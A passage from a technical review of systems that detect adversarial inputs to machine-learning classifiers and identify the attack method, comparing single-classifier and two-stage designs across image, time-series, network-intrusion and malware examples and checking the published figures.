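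To improve identification, Manohar-Alers and colleagues merged attacks that DeClaW often confused. FGSM, BIM, PGD, a spatial attack and one version of APGD each kept their own class, while the other six, including CW, DeepFool and Square, became one group. Identification accuracy rose by 21% to 93.5%, and detection accuracy stayed the same. That fits the formula above, since grouping the attacks doesn't change the sum of their probabilities. But the 93.5% doesn't measure whether DeClaW can separate attacks within the merged group, such as CW and DeepFool.

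The attacked images also all came from one 10,000-photograph subset of CIFAR-10, while the clean ones came from all six subsets. If the target model had been trained on only some of the subsets, its activations could differ between them even without an attack, and DeClaW could have learned that difference.

The more recent *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses a single classifier to sort driving-camera images into a benign class and three attack classes. Poltergeist uses sound to disturb the camera's stabiliser, which blurs the image. SNAL adds a bounded perturbation that makes object detectors report objects that aren't there. ESIA uses electromagnetic interference to produce coloured strips. The blur and the strips can be plainly visible, so Poltergeist and ESIA produce adversarial inputs only in a broad sense.

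The classifier receives images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments. A small network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One attention module then checks whether the three views agree, another checks whether the scene changes plausibly between the two moments, and a final layer chooses among the four classes.

In a driving simulator, Sahu and colleagues trained AD² on 11,210 samples from one route and tested it on 4,450 from another. It classified every test sample correctly, while an earlier detector, CyberDet, classified 98.1% correctly. AD² has 1.1 million parameters and takes 0.16 milliseconds per decision, compared with 23.5 million and 0.26 milliseconds for CyberDet.

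Even with a perfect score on 1,780 benign samples, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.17%, which at 20 images per second would mean a false alarm every 30 seconds. The attackers also knew nothing about the detector. Blur, ghost objects and coloured strips look very different from one another, so this test shows that one pass is enough for easily distinguished attacks, but doesn't show whether it is enough for pairs like CW and DeepFool.

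### Reasons to separate the stages

A sequence gives the defender an explicit threshold for false alarms. *AMDS* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026), a defence for network traffic, sets its threshold to flag 10% of clean inputs. A single classifier can also have such a threshold, applied to the sum of its attack probabilities. A defender who finds DeClaW's 7% false-alarm rate too high could raise that threshold without retraining.

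Class imbalance is a similar case. The training data for the network-security test in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* held 4,147,289 normal records and 820,903 adversarial ones from eight attacks. Normal records outnumber adversarial ones by about five to one, and those from the average attack by about forty to one. Uddin, Aryal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Hierarchical Classification for Intrusion Detection System* that imbalanced data bias a single classifier towards "normal", so it misses more attacks. Summing the attack probabilities would remove the part of this bias that comes from splitting the attacks into many small classes, but it would not help if the classifier had learned the rare classes badly.

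The training data may also contain a much larger share of attacks than real traffic does. Suppose half of the training inputs were adversarial, but only one in 100 is adversarial in use. A detector output of 0.90 then corresponds to a real probability of about 8%. The defender can correct for this difference in either design, but in the sequence the identifier needs no correction for the amount of clean traffic. The defender can also train the identifier on equal numbers of each attack while training the detector on as much clean data as possible.

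The case for separate stages is stronger when the two tasks need different features, as Goebel and colleagues' three networks show within one experiment. The table gives the networks' mean average precision, a score that reaches 1 when a network ranks every correct case above every incorrect one.

| Task | Image itself | Laplacian | Co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean or adversarial | 0.921 | 0.955 | 0.970 |
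| Clean, FGSM or PGD | 0.919 | 0.961 | 0.978 |
| Clean, ResNet50 or VGG16 as source model | 0.925 | 0.834 | 0.865 |
| All 13 classes | 0.928 | 0.766 | 0.835 |

Co-occurrence matrices were best for both detecting an attack and identifying its method, so one network could do both. But the image itself was best for identifying the source model, perhaps because the matrices don't record where in the image the changes occur. A defender who wants to know the source model could detect attacks with co-occurrence matrices and pass only the flagged images to a second network that takes the image itself as input.

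The sequence can also save computation on clean traffic. If a detector takes 1 millisecond, an identifier takes 20, and the detector flags 6% of inputs, the sequence averages 1 + 0.06 × 20 = 2.2 milliseconds per input. A single classifier that needs the identifier's features would take about 20 milliseconds for every input. REDRL cannot save this time because it must reconstruct each image before it can classify it as clean.

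Skipping the later steps saves no time overall if those steps are already fast. Olukola and Rahimi first let six models vote on each input and accept it at once if the models are confident and agree. This settled 76.5% of the inputs and avoided most of the Mahalanobis calculations. Yet throughput fell from 6,172 to 4,989 inputs per second, because deciding where to send each input took longer than the calculations it saved. Extra stages can also require a lot of computation. *A Scalable Hierarchical Intrusion Detection System for Internet of Vehicles* (2025) points out that an ensemble of decision trees must run every tree at each of its three levels.

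When a new attack appears, a defender with two stages can retrain only the identifier, leaving the detector's threshold and measured false-positive rate unchanged. Adding a class for the attack to a single classifier usually means retraining and retesting the part that recognises clean inputs as well.

Retraining a classifier on new attacks can also make it worse at classifying old ones. In *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems*, Alboushy, Jafar and colleagues (2026) classify ordinary web attacks, such as password guessing, from server logs. They trained on three attack types, then retrained with three more. They measured performance by F1, which is high only if a classifier finds most cases of a class and is usually right when it names that class. F1 rose from 0.465 to 0.784 on data with the new attacks, but fell from 0.905 to 0.817 on data with the old ones.

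The defender can retrain only the identifier if the detector already flags the new attack. If the detector detects the attack poorly, as Xie and colleagues' text detector did with VIPER on one dataset, the defender has to retrain both stages.

### What the second stage never sees

The main drawback of the sequence is that the identifier can't correct a missed attack. An adversarial input that the detector passes as clean never reaches the identifier, even if its features would have made the attack obvious. The errors of the two stages also compound.

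A fast first step can let through a large share of the attacks. Olukola and Rahimi's test set contained 2,000 clean inputs and 500 from each of seven attacks, 5,500 in all. If the 76.5% acceptance rate was measured on this set, as their matching accuracy figures suggest, the first step accepted about 4,200 inputs. At most 2,000 of these were clean, so it must have accepted at least 63% of the adversarial inputs. Many of these were probably failed attacks, since an ordinary vote of the six models was 95.9% accurate on FGSM. The accepted attacks may therefore have caused few errors in the traffic labels, but the later steps could not identify them.

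Olukola and Rahimi also use attack identification to help detection. For inputs that go further, they guess the attack's group before the final detection decision and use the guess to weight each suspicion signal. They report that this raised the average AUC from 0.579 to 0.942. The size of the gain is hard to explain, because on FGSM their method reached 0.943, while weights tuned on FGSM itself reached only 0.743 with the same signals.

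Other designs combine the two approaches. *A Single-Point Measurement Framework for Robust Cyber-Attack Diagnosis in Smart Microgrids* (2025) describes a system that first finds the faulty inverter in a small power grid and then the faulty switch inside it. When the first stage is unsure, the input goes to a single classifier that covers everything. A defence against adversarial inputs could similarly send doubtful cases to a classifier with K + 1 answers. The defender could then lower the detection threshold, because the later classifier could correct some of the extra false alarms by answering "clean". Attacks that the detector confidently classifies as clean would still get through.

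### Comparisons on the same data

No published study appears to compare the two designs on the same adversarial inputs. The nearest comparisons come from ordinary intrusion detection, where the attacks are database break-ins, traffic floods and the like, rather than small perturbations computed to fool a model.

Alboushy and colleagues compared a single seven-class classifier with a two-stage system on 9,232 log entries, of which 8,021 came from attacks. All the classifiers were ensembles of decision trees built with LightGBM or XGBoost. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class.

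| Design | Missed attacks | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single classifier, LightGBM | 143 | 0.926 |
| Single classifier, XGBoost | 174 | 0.905 |
| LightGBM, then XGBoost | 131 | 0.906 |

Alboushy and colleagues prefer the sequence because it missed the fewest attacks. Only its first stage affects that number, so the fair comparison is with the single LightGBM classifier. The sequence missed 12 fewer of the 8,021 attacks, which could be chance, and both designs wrongly flagged 12 normal entries. If the single classifier chose its most probable class, summing its six attack probabilities might have caught some of the attacks it missed. The F1 comparison is less clear because the best single classifier and the sequence's second stage used different algorithms.

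Uddin and colleagues ran a broader test, with ten algorithms on ten datasets. Their sequence first separated normal inputs from attacks, then identified the attack family, and then the specific attack. They found no significant difference in overall performance, but the single classifiers passed more attacks as normal, while the sequences more often confused one attack with another. Uddin and colleagues consider confusing attacks less dangerous, since the system still raises an alarm. One would expect this difference in mistakes if the single classifiers chose the most probable class without adding up the probabilities of the attacks.

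A fair test on adversarial inputs would use the same features and training data for both designs, sum the single classifier's attack probabilities into one detection score, and compare the two designs at the same false-positive rate. The TCAB collection of attacked texts would suit this test well because Asthana and colleagues have already trained both kinds of classifier on it.

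## Three complete pipelines, step by step

Several recent systems run the whole sequence, from a received input to a response that depends on the attack. ReLATE+ works on time series and uses the attack group to choose a new target model. AR-NIDS and AMDS work on network traffic. AR-NIDS only reports the name of the attack method, while AMDS uses a rough guess about the attack to adjust its calculations.

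### ReLATE+: a verdict on a whole dataset

*ReLATE+* protects models that classify time series, such as recordings from motion sensors. It examines a whole dataset at a time and labels it clean, partially attacked or fully attacked.

Its developers first built a database of past results. They trained 14 kinds of neural network on each of six public datasets and attacked the trained networks with seven methods. They stored each network's accuracy and the attack success rate, defined here as the share of inputs whose predicted label the attack changed. In the tests, they treated each dataset in turn as new and used the results from the other five as the database.

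The detector has two versions. The Fourier version measures the frequencies in a recording as a whole, and the wavelet version also captures when rapid changes happen. Each learns from clean recordings how much variation is normal, and flags any recording that deviates more than nearly all the clean ones. ReLATE+ calculates the share of recordings that each version flags and keeps the higher share. It labels the dataset clean if that share is below 13%, fully attacked if it is above 87%, and partially attacked if it is in between.

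The NATOPS dataset, for example, has 180 test recordings. After an attack with AutoPGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, the Fourier version flags 163 recordings (90.6%) and the wavelet version flags 87 (48.3%). The higher share is above the 87% threshold, so the verdict is "fully attacked".

An XGBoost classifier then chooses between two attack groups. The first contains FGSM, AutoPGD, BIM and MIM, which is BIM with momentum. The second contains DeepFool, the Boundary Attack and ElasticNet, which limits the L1 and L2 size of the perturbation together. On NATOPS, the classifier is right 97.4% of the time for attacks in the first group.

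ReLATE+ now attacks every stored dataset with all four methods in that group. A small neural network turns each dataset into embeddings, and for each method ReLATE+ finds the stored dataset most similar to the new one. It then takes the dataset matched most often and selects the three networks with the lowest attack success rates on it. ReLATE+ trains these three on the new data, tests them and deploys the best.

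The next table shows the share of recordings each version flagged in clean data and in data altered by DeepFool, the attack that caused the most trouble.

| Dataset | Clean, Fourier | Clean, wavelet | DeepFool, Fourier | DeepFool, wavelet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UWaveGestureLibrary | 7.5% | 5.6% | 87.7% | 41.3% |
| ERing | 12.2% | 12.2% | 100% | 57.0% |
| BasicMotions | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Cricket | 6.9% | 4.2% | 54.2% | 30.6% |
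| NATOPS | 12.2% | 9.4% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| ArticularyWordRecognition | 3.7% | 3.3% | 98.7% | 100% |

ReLATE+ correctly classified five of the six clean datasets and 40 of the 42 dataset-attack combinations. It misclassified Cricket and NATOPS under DeepFool as partially attacked.

Keeping the higher share caused the false alarm on BasicMotions. The Fourier version flagged all 40 clean recordings, so the higher share was 100% even though the wavelet version correctly flagged none. The developers chose this rule because they consider a missed attack more harmful than a false alarm. The rule helped on NATOPS, where the wavelet version flagged 48% to 61% of the recordings attacked with methods from the first group, while the Fourier version flagged 91% to 100%.

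Keeping the lower share would have been worse, because the Fourier version flagged no BasicMotions recordings under five of the seven attacks, so the attacked data would have looked clean. On this dataset, the Fourier version tends to flag clean recordings and miss attacked ones. A check on spare clean recordings would have revealed the problem. A defender could then switch off the Fourier version for BasicMotions and rely on the wavelet version, which gave the right verdict on the clean data and under all seven attacks.

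The Fourier version had previously flagged every clean recording. In another test, when the developers attacked only part of BasicMotions, the Fourier version flagged nothing, although 20% to 80% of the data was still clean. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

The verdict on a dataset can also hide what happens to individual recordings. DeepFool on NATOPS counts as a near miss, since "partially attacked" is at least a warning. But the detector flagged only 28 of the 180 attacked recordings, compared with 22 of the 180 clean ones, so it hardly noticed the attack. (The paper's text puts both DeepFool failures at around 50%, which fits only Cricket.)

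In the same way, ReLATE+ correctly classified the NATOPS and ERing datasets as clean even though it flagged 12.2% of their recordings, because its threshold is 13%. That false-positive rate would be high for a detector that judges inputs one at a time. Two more false alarms on NATOPS would have changed its classification. The developers chose the threshold with validation data from these same six datasets, so it could easily misclassify a new one.

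A small attack could also go unnoticed. Suppose an attacker altered 15 of the 300 recordings in ArticularyWordRecognition and the detector flagged all 15. The flagged share would rise from about 4% to about 8.5%, and the dataset would still count as clean.

If a dataset is partially attacked, ReLATE+ estimates the attacked share as 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. It then splits the data into five parts and treats a part as attacked if the detector flags more than half of it. The developers tried five attack patterns on each dataset. ReLATE+ recognised all 30 cases as partial attacks and estimated the attacked share correctly in 26. The paper attributes the errors to DeepFool on NATOPS and ArticularyWordRecognition, but its table shows two errors on NATOPS, one on Cricket, one on ERing and none on ArticularyWordRecognition.

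These tests used a fairly large limit, ε = 0.1, for the attacks that have one. At ε = 0.01, the average share of attacked recordings that were flagged fell from about 83% to 57% for the Fourier version and from about 91% to 44% for the wavelet version. The group classifier's accuracy on the first group fell less, from 92.2% to 87.3%. But the second group's attacks have no such limit, so the developers could not vary ε for them, and a classifier that had become more inclined to answer "first group" could have scored just as well.

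At ε = 0.1, accuracy averaged 88.69% over both groups, with 92.21% for the first and 84.93% for the second. Always choosing the first group would be right for four of the seven attacks, or 57%. ReLATE+ needs to choose only one group for a fully attacked dataset, so errors on single recordings may matter little. If it takes the most common answer, it will choose the correct group whenever the classifier is right on more than half of the recordings.

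The final choice of model worked well. On clean data, the networks ReLATE+ chose averaged 93.45% accuracy, compared with 95.00% for the best of the 14 and 81.00% for a random choice. On fully attacked data, the attack success rate against them was 1.9 percentage points higher than against the most resistant network and 16.3 points lower than against a random one. ReLATE+ took about a quarter of the time needed to train and attack all 14.

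But even the best available network may not be very resistant. On UWaveGestureLibrary, attacks still changed 42.9% of the chosen network's predictions. The developers didn't test the system with a wrong group label or without one, so it's unclear how much the label contributes. Much of the benefit could come from finding a similar dataset.

### AR-NIDS: one of eight names

AR-NIDS, the system in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, classifies network records one at a time. Each record summarises a connection in numbers, such as its duration and the amount of data sent. About 18% of the 6.3 million original records come from ordinary network attacks, such as password guessing or floods of traffic. An adversarial record is one of these malicious records that an attack method has altered to look normal.

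AR-NIDS first rescales every feature of a record to the range 0 to 1. A LightGBM ensemble of decision trees then labels the record as normal, attack or adversarial. If the label is "adversarial", a second LightGBM classifier predicts which of eight attack methods was used. A password-guessing record altered by FGSM should therefore be labelled "adversarial" and then "FGSM".

All the adversarial records come from transfer attacks that use a small neural network as the source model. The attacker knows nothing about AR-NIDS. But both stages of AR-NIDS learned from the same eight attack methods used in the tests, with the same settings and source model, so only the target model is new.

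The table combines the results of the two stages. The first column gives the share of adversarial records that the first stage classified as normal. For each attack method, recall is the share of its records that the second stage identified correctly, and precision is the share of records attributed to the method that came from it.

| Attack method | Passed as normal | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
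| FGSM | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PGD | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepFool | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ZOO | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HopSkipJump | 0 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| JSMA | 0 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| CW (L2) | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| CW (L∞) | 0 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Overall accuracy was 0.97, and almost all the mistakes were confusions among the last four methods in the table.

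The test gave the second stage all 205,224 adversarial test records, including the 27% of ZOO records that the first stage passes as normal. In the pipeline, the second stage wouldn't receive those records, so these results don't show how it would perform there. It also wouldn't receive adversarial records that the first stage labels as ordinary attacks, which the first column leaves out because they haven't evaded detection.

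The near-perfect separation of FGSM and PGD is surprising, since the two are closely related. One possible reason is that each method ran with a single configuration, so the classifier could learn the traces of those settings. Another is that the attacks changed the rescaled numbers rather than real network traffic. If a feature counts packets, for example, an attack might turn 12 packets into 12.3. A classifier could recognise an attack by such impossible values, but an attacker who has to send real packets could not produce them.

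The paper gives two different figures for how often the attacks fooled the 15 undefended models. The abstract and the conclusion put the average attack success rate at 0.41, while the results sections put it at 0.56. (Success here means that a model labels an adversarial record as normal.) The second figure fits the rest of the paper. It defines a robustness index as

(balanced accuracy + macro F1 − attack success rate + 1) / 3,

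where balanced accuracy is the average recall over the classes. The undefended models averaged 0.79 for balanced accuracy, 0.80 for macro F1 and 0.68 for the index. With a success rate of 0.56, the formula gives 0.68, but with 0.41 it gives 0.73.

The first stage of AR-NIDS reduced the attacks' average success rate to 0.03, with balanced accuracy and macro F1 both at 0.98. Part of this improvement comes from the choice of LightGBM, which resisted the attacks better than most models without a defence. Without one, its recall on malicious records fell from 98% to 87% when the test included adversarial records. Given the number of records of each kind, it must have missed about a quarter of the adversarial ones. The training on adversarial records and the ensemble therefore still account for a large drop, from about 0.25 to 0.03.

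Combining models without adversarial training did not help much. Three ways of combining the strongest undefended models had success rates of 0.52 to 0.60. These models probably shared weaknesses, so the same altered records fooled many of them.

Nothing in AR-NIDS depends on the name that the second stage produces. It goes to whoever investigates the alarm.

### AMDS: a guess that changes the detector

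AMDS, by Olukola and Rahimi, identifies the attack method more crudely but uses the result inside the pipeline. Its input is a network record with 77 features. Six models of different kinds, including decision trees and a neural network, each estimate the probability that the record is benign and the probability that it belongs to each of six types of network attack.

AMDS accepts the models' joint answer at once if its probability is above 0.85 and their disagreement is below 0.15. Disagreement is the variance of the six models' probabilities for each traffic type, averaged over the seven types. But even if each model were completely certain of a different type, this average would be only 0.12 (or 0.14 using sample variance). Unless the program rescales the value first, the disagreement condition is always met and only the probability condition has any effect.

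For the remaining records, AMDS calculates three signals and scales each to the range from 0 to 1:

- entropy, H, which is high when the models' combined prediction is uncertain;
- disagreement, D;
- anomaly, A, the Mahalanobis distance from benign training traffic.

The suspicion score is a weighted sum, αH + βD + γA, with weights that add up to 1. AMDS sets the weights according to the attack category it predicts. If A is above 0.5, it predicts a distribution-shift attack, which changes the statistics of the traffic without using the target model. Otherwise, it predicts a gradient-based attack.

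Suppose a record has H = 0.6, D = 0.5 and A = 0.2. The generic weights, which Olukola and Rahimi chose for all attacks together, are 0.163, 0.333 and 0.504, and give a score of 0.37. Since A is below 0.5, AMDS switches to the weights for gradient-based attacks, 0.294, 0.452 and 0.253, which give a score of 0.45. AMDS uses this second score to decide whether to flag the record. The published algorithm calculates the generic score but never uses it.

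If AMDS flags the record, it uses the six models again to predict the traffic type, but gives more weight to those that are more accurate against the guessed category. Each model's weight is proportional to the cube of that accuracy. If there were only two models, with accuracies of 90% and 60%, their weights would be 77% and 23%. When A is close to 0.5 (between 0.41 and 0.59), the guess is doubtful, so AMDS averages these weights with equal ones.

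AMDS outputs a decision on whether the record is adversarial and the name of a traffic type, such as "botnet". Olukola and Rahimi call naming the traffic type "attack classification", but it doesn't identify the method that altered the record. Their 84.8% accuracy is also for the traffic type. Only the guess between two categories concerns the adversarial method, and AMDS leaves it out of the final output.

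#### Weights and detection scores

Olukola and Rahimi tested five gradient-based attacks, including SPSA, which estimates the gradient from queries. The two distribution-shift attacks are Injection, which adds a little random noise to every feature, and Morphing, which raises every feature by 5% of its standard deviation. The table shows the weights that worked best for each attack and the AUC with three choices of weights.

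| Attack | Entropy | Disagreement | Anomaly | AUC, generic weights | AUC, attack's own weights | AUC, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.260 | 0.528 | 0.212 | 0.545 | 0.743 | 0.943 |
| PGD (L∞) | 0.269 | 0.465 | 0.267 | 0.552 | 0.759 | 0.943 |
| PGD (L2) | not given | not given | not given | 0.218 | 0.502 | 0.885 |
| CW | 0.306 | 0.434 | 0.261 | 0.565 | 0.748 | 0.945 |
| SPSA | 0.293 | 0.448 | 0.259 | 0.551 | 0.758 | 0.943 |
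| Injection | 0.433 | 0.360 | 0.207 | 0.652 | 0.896 | 0.966 |
| Morphing | 0.454 | 0.013 | 0.533 | 0.967 | 0.988 | 0.971 |
| Average | | | | 0.579 | 0.771 | 0.942 |

The weights make sense. Gradient-based attacks exploit particular models, so the six models give different outputs for the resulting input. Morphing moves every feature in the same direction, which rarely happens in clean traffic, so the anomaly signal detects it easily.

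The guess was right for all seven attack types. The paper supports this with average anomaly scores, which were 0.15 to 0.25 for the gradient-based attacks and 0.68 to 0.85 for the other two, so individual records may still fall on the wrong side of the 0.5 threshold. Olukola and Rahimi tuned that threshold to make the guess as accurate as possible, and they warn against expecting the same result with other attacks.

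The detection results are harder to accept, because the paper contains two unresolved contradictions. The first concerns the generic weights, which reportedly reach an AUC of 0.971 on all attacks combined, although the average in the table is 0.579. When every attack is compared with the same clean records, the combined AUC is an average of the separate AUCs, weighted by the number of attack records, so it can't exceed the highest of them, which is 0.967 for Morphing. Olukola and Rahimi excluded PGD with an L2 limit when they learned the weights, but removing it from the average raises the figure only to 0.64.

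The second contradiction is that the two-stage detector has an average AUC of 0.942, but in the paper's robustness table it detects only 2.4% of FGSM attacks, 1.8% of PGD attacks with an L∞ limit and 14.0% of PGD attacks with an L2 limit. Olukola and Rahimi set the threshold to flag 10% of clean records, so a detector that flagged 10% of all records at random would have caught more of the first two attacks.

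The two results can't both describe the same scores. If 10% of clean records are above the threshold and 97.6% of FGSM records are below it, the clean record has the higher score in at least 9.8% of clean-FGSM pairs. The AUC for FGSM could then be at most about 0.90, but the paper reports 0.943.

The first step of AMDS might explain the gap. The detection rates may describe the complete system, including the records accepted at that step, while the AUC describes scores for all records. The paper's routing figures are consistent with this. Only 9.0% of records reached the last step, which AMDS reserves for those it flags. If this was the mixed test set of 2,000 clean and 3,500 adversarial records, AMDS flagged at most 495 records. Even if all of those were adversarial, it detected only 14% of the adversarial records. A defender should therefore not expect the complete system to detect attacks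 as well as the AUC suggests.

#### Effect on the traffic labels

A low detection rate does less harm if the attacks mostly fail. The baseline, which gives the six models equal votes, classified the traffic type correctly for an average of 92.5% of records across the five gradient-based attacks, compared with 98.3% on clean traffic. AMDS averaged 91.0% on these attacks.

The gain came from the other two attacks. AMDS raised accuracy from 54.5% to 83.8% on Injection and from 49.1% to 55.2% on Morphing, and the overall average rose from 80.9% to 84.8%. On clean traffic, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.3%. When Olukola and Rahimi replaced the adjusted model weights with equal ones, overall accuracy dropped to 81.1%, so most of the benefit depends on using the guess to reweight the models. Using only the generic detection weights had a similar effect, probably because AMDS reweights the models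 only for records it has flagged.

On a second dataset, UNSW-NB15, AMDS was about as accurate as the baseline (52.7% compared with 52.9%). Olukola and Rahimi suggest that the attacks were too strong there. With the same limit per feature, a perturbation of 190 features can be √(190/77) = 1.57 times as long as one of 77. But when they halved the limit, the baseline's accuracy fell slightly, to 51.5%, so the size of the perturbation can't be the whole explanation.

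Olukola and Rahimi also ran two attacks designed using knowledge of how AMDS works. Both were meant to lower the suspicion score while keeping the record misclassified. The first started from benign records and searched in random directions, and the second started from FGSM records and estimated a gradient. Neither lowered the suspicion score. AMDS had an accuracy of 96.1% against the first and 94.4% against the second. The attack success rates were 2.1% and 4.2%, and AMDS flagged 5.0% and 3.1% of the records, respectively.

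### A second stage that looks for missed attacks

Some two-stage systems have a different purpose. *Combination of General-Purpose and Attack-Specific Detectors against Adversarial Malware* (Namura, Kimura and Cheng, 2025) describes a detector for Android apps whose first stage labels an app as malware or benign. Apps labelled benign then go through four more detectors, each trained on malware altered by one attack method. If any of the four raises an alarm, the system labels the app as malware.

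Here the second stage examines what the first stage passed, instead of what it flagged as is usual, so it can correct missed attacks. With a plain neural network as the first stage, accuracy on malware altered with FGSM rose from 2.84% to 99.19%. But the system doesn't identify the attack method. Knowing which detector raised the alarm might help identify it, although Namura and colleagues don't test this, and several detectors could recognise the same altered app.

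### What a defender can do with the label

ReLATE+ and AMDS use their labels to change how they classify later inputs or the current one. *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness* (Maini, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposes PROTECTOR, which uses its label more directly. The first stage predicts the type of perturbation, for example whether it has an L1, L2 or L∞ limit. The second stage sends the input to a classifier trained to resist that type.

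PROTECTOR uses this design because a single classifier trained against several types of perturbation usually resists each less well than a specialist does. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it did over 5% better than earlier defences when the attacker could use any of the three types. Maini and colleagues argue that an attacker also faces a trade-off, because a perturbation that misleads the first stage tends to be less effective against the classifier that follows.

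Using specialists helps only if the attack label is right often enough. Suppose a general classifier is correct on 60% of attacked inputs, while a specialist is correct on 70% of inputs from its own attack type and 40% of the others. If the label is right with probability p, the specialists' average accuracy is 70p + 40(1 − p) percent, which is above 60% only if p is greater than two thirds. With p = 0.89, about the accuracy of ReLATE+'s group classifier, their average would be 66.7%.

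A false alarm sends a clean input to a specialist that may handle clean data less well. This may explain AMDS's lower accuracy on clean traffic. A defender who expects few attacks could lose more accuracy on clean inputs than the specialists gain on adversarial ones.

The label can also help analysts. An analyst who sees many AR-NIDS alarms labeled with the same attack method might look for a common source or test the target model against that method. Counting the labels would show which methods are in use, but first-stage errors would distort the counts. AR-NIDS, for example, would undercount ZOO by at least a quarter.

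Dotter and colleagues hope that attribution will help researchers understand the techniques attackers use in practice, including how they introduce an attack into a system. Investigators would probably need evidence other than the perturbation, such as access logs, to learn how an attack was introduced.

Nicholson and Emanuele suggest that the threat of attribution could deter attackers. Because the common attack methods are public, this seems plausible only for an attacker who uses unusual private code. A closed-set classifier, such as the one in AR-NIDS, would mislabel that attacker's method.

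## Attack families, confused labels and unknown attacks

AR-NIDS distinguishes among eight attack methods, while ReLATE+ and AMDS distinguish between two broad groups. A second stage could also identify the norm that limits the perturbation, the perturbation's size, or the method together with its settings. The choice of labels affects the classifier's accuracy, what a defender can do with its output, and what happens when an attacker uses a method absent from the training data.

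### How detailed the labels should be

Finer labels give an investigator more information, but they leave fewer training examples for each class. In *Scalable Attribution of Adversarial Attacks via Multi-Task Learning* (2023), three attack methods and five source models give 15 classes. Splitting each class by 20 values of a setting such as ε gives 300, such as "FGSM, InceptionV3, 10/255". The training set has 48,000 images in both cases, so each class has 3,200 images with the coarse labels and only 160 with the fine ones. With 300 classes, the classifiers still did better than random guessing, though a random guess is right only once in 300 tries on average.

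Treating the values of a quantity like ε as separate classes also discards their order, so predicting a slightly wrong ε counts as much as predicting the wrong method. Nicholson and Emanuele suggest combining a classifier for the method with a numerical estimate of ε, much as an object detector classifies an object and estimates the coordinates of its bounding box.

### Families by formula, by appearance and by remedy

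Nicholson and Emanuele group attacks by what the attacker can access and how the attack limits the perturbation. FGSM and PGD belong to one family because both use gradients and limit the perturbation's size. Square also limits the size but uses only the model's outputs. Patch attacks limit the perturbation's area instead of its size.

In *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense* (2024), Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli wanted to know whether someone testing a defence could group similar attacks and try one from each group instead of all of them. They argue that grouping attacks by formula works poorly, because a small change in the formula can greatly change the perturbation and the attack's success rate.

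The study ran up to 12 attacks, with many settings, on 100 CIFAR-10 images and two target models. It described each perturbation with 12 numbers, including the usual norms and several measures of image quality. It then tested whether a clustering algorithm grouped the same attacks together, and whether a predictor trained on one attack could predict when another attack would succeed or be caught by a detector.

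Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, which both move along the class boundary, were the only pair that clearly formed a family. On the smaller model, predictors trained on one attack forecast the detection of the other with correlations of 0.70 and 0.64, where 0 means no better than chance. FGSM and BIM had correlations of 0.50 and 0.60 on the larger model but only 0.004 and 0.12 on the smaller one, even though BIM is FGSM applied repeatedly. On the smaller model, ElasticNet's perturbations also resembled those of the two boundary attacks, although nothing in its formula explains the resemblance.

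Some of this may come from the attack settings. MagNet, one of the detectors, caught 6% of FGSM images, 63% of BIM images and 99% of PGD images. The paper lists values of ε up to 0.01 for FGSM, 0.1 for BIM and 10 for PGD, although the PGD entry largely repeats the one for another attack and may be a mistake. If the PGD perturbations really were much larger, a detector would respond to them differently whatever formula produced them. Comparing perturbations of equal size would be a fairer test of the attack formulas.

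Nicholson and Emanuele's network told the attacks apart almost perfectly from the whole perturbation. Puccetti and colleagues conclude that different attack methods don't leave measurably different perturbations, but this applies only to the 12 numbers they used, which discard most of the pattern.

Another option is to merge the attacks that a classifier confuses, as Manohar-Alers and colleagues did for DeClaW. The resulting groups can combine attacks that work in quite different ways. For AR-NIDS, one group would contain CW, HopSkipJump and JSMA. The groups also depend on the features and training data, so a defender who changes either may need new groups.

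If the label decides how to respond, it makes more sense to group attacks by which defence stops them. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, combining several ordinary models hardly hindered PGD and FGSM, which still succeeded 98% and 95% of the time, while training on adversarial records cut this to 5% and 3%. For CW with an L∞ limit, combining models worked better (9%) than adversarial training (39%), but adversarial training worked well against CW with an L2 limit. The two versions of CW therefore call for different defences, although they are among the attacks the classifier most often confused. Merging their labels would raise the classifier's accuracy but hide which defence to use.

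### Confused attacks on speaker recognition

Villalba and colleagues tried several kinds of labels on the same attacked speech. They attacked a speaker-identification model with eight attacks: FGSM, iterative FGSM (another name for BIM), three versions of PGD and three of CW. They drew the settings at random for each recording, so the limit ε, for example, could be anywhere from 0.000003 to 0.03. Their classifier therefore couldn't rely on one fixed configuration, as the AR-NIDS classifier could.

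The classifier's design comes from speaker recognition. It computes features for each short stretch of a recording, then takes their mean and standard deviation over time, so that recordings of any length produce the same number of values. Another layer reduces these to ten numbers, which Villalba and colleagues call the attack signature. The final layers turn the signature into probabilities for "benign" and the eight attacks. The training loss favors scoring the correct class above the others by a margin, which pulls signatures of the same attack closer together. After training, an investigator can discard the final layers and compare signatures directly.

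Besides its overall accuracy of 90.2%, the classifier recognised 98.8% of benign recordings. Most of its errors were between close relatives:

| True attack | Named correctly | Most common wrong name | Correct if the two classes are merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (L2) | 42.7% | PGD (L1), 46.5% | 89.2% |
| PGD (L∞) | 74.6% | Iterative FGSM, 12.5% | 87.1% |
| Iterative FGSM | 82.4% | PGD (L∞), 10.9% | 93.3% |
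| CW (L2) | 82.9% | CW (L∞), 11.4% | 94.3% |
| PGD (L1) | 91.4% | PGD (L2), 6.2% | 97.6% |

The way PGD works helps explain the first row. Every version updates the perturbation by the same rule,

δ_new = P(δ + α · sign(gradient)),

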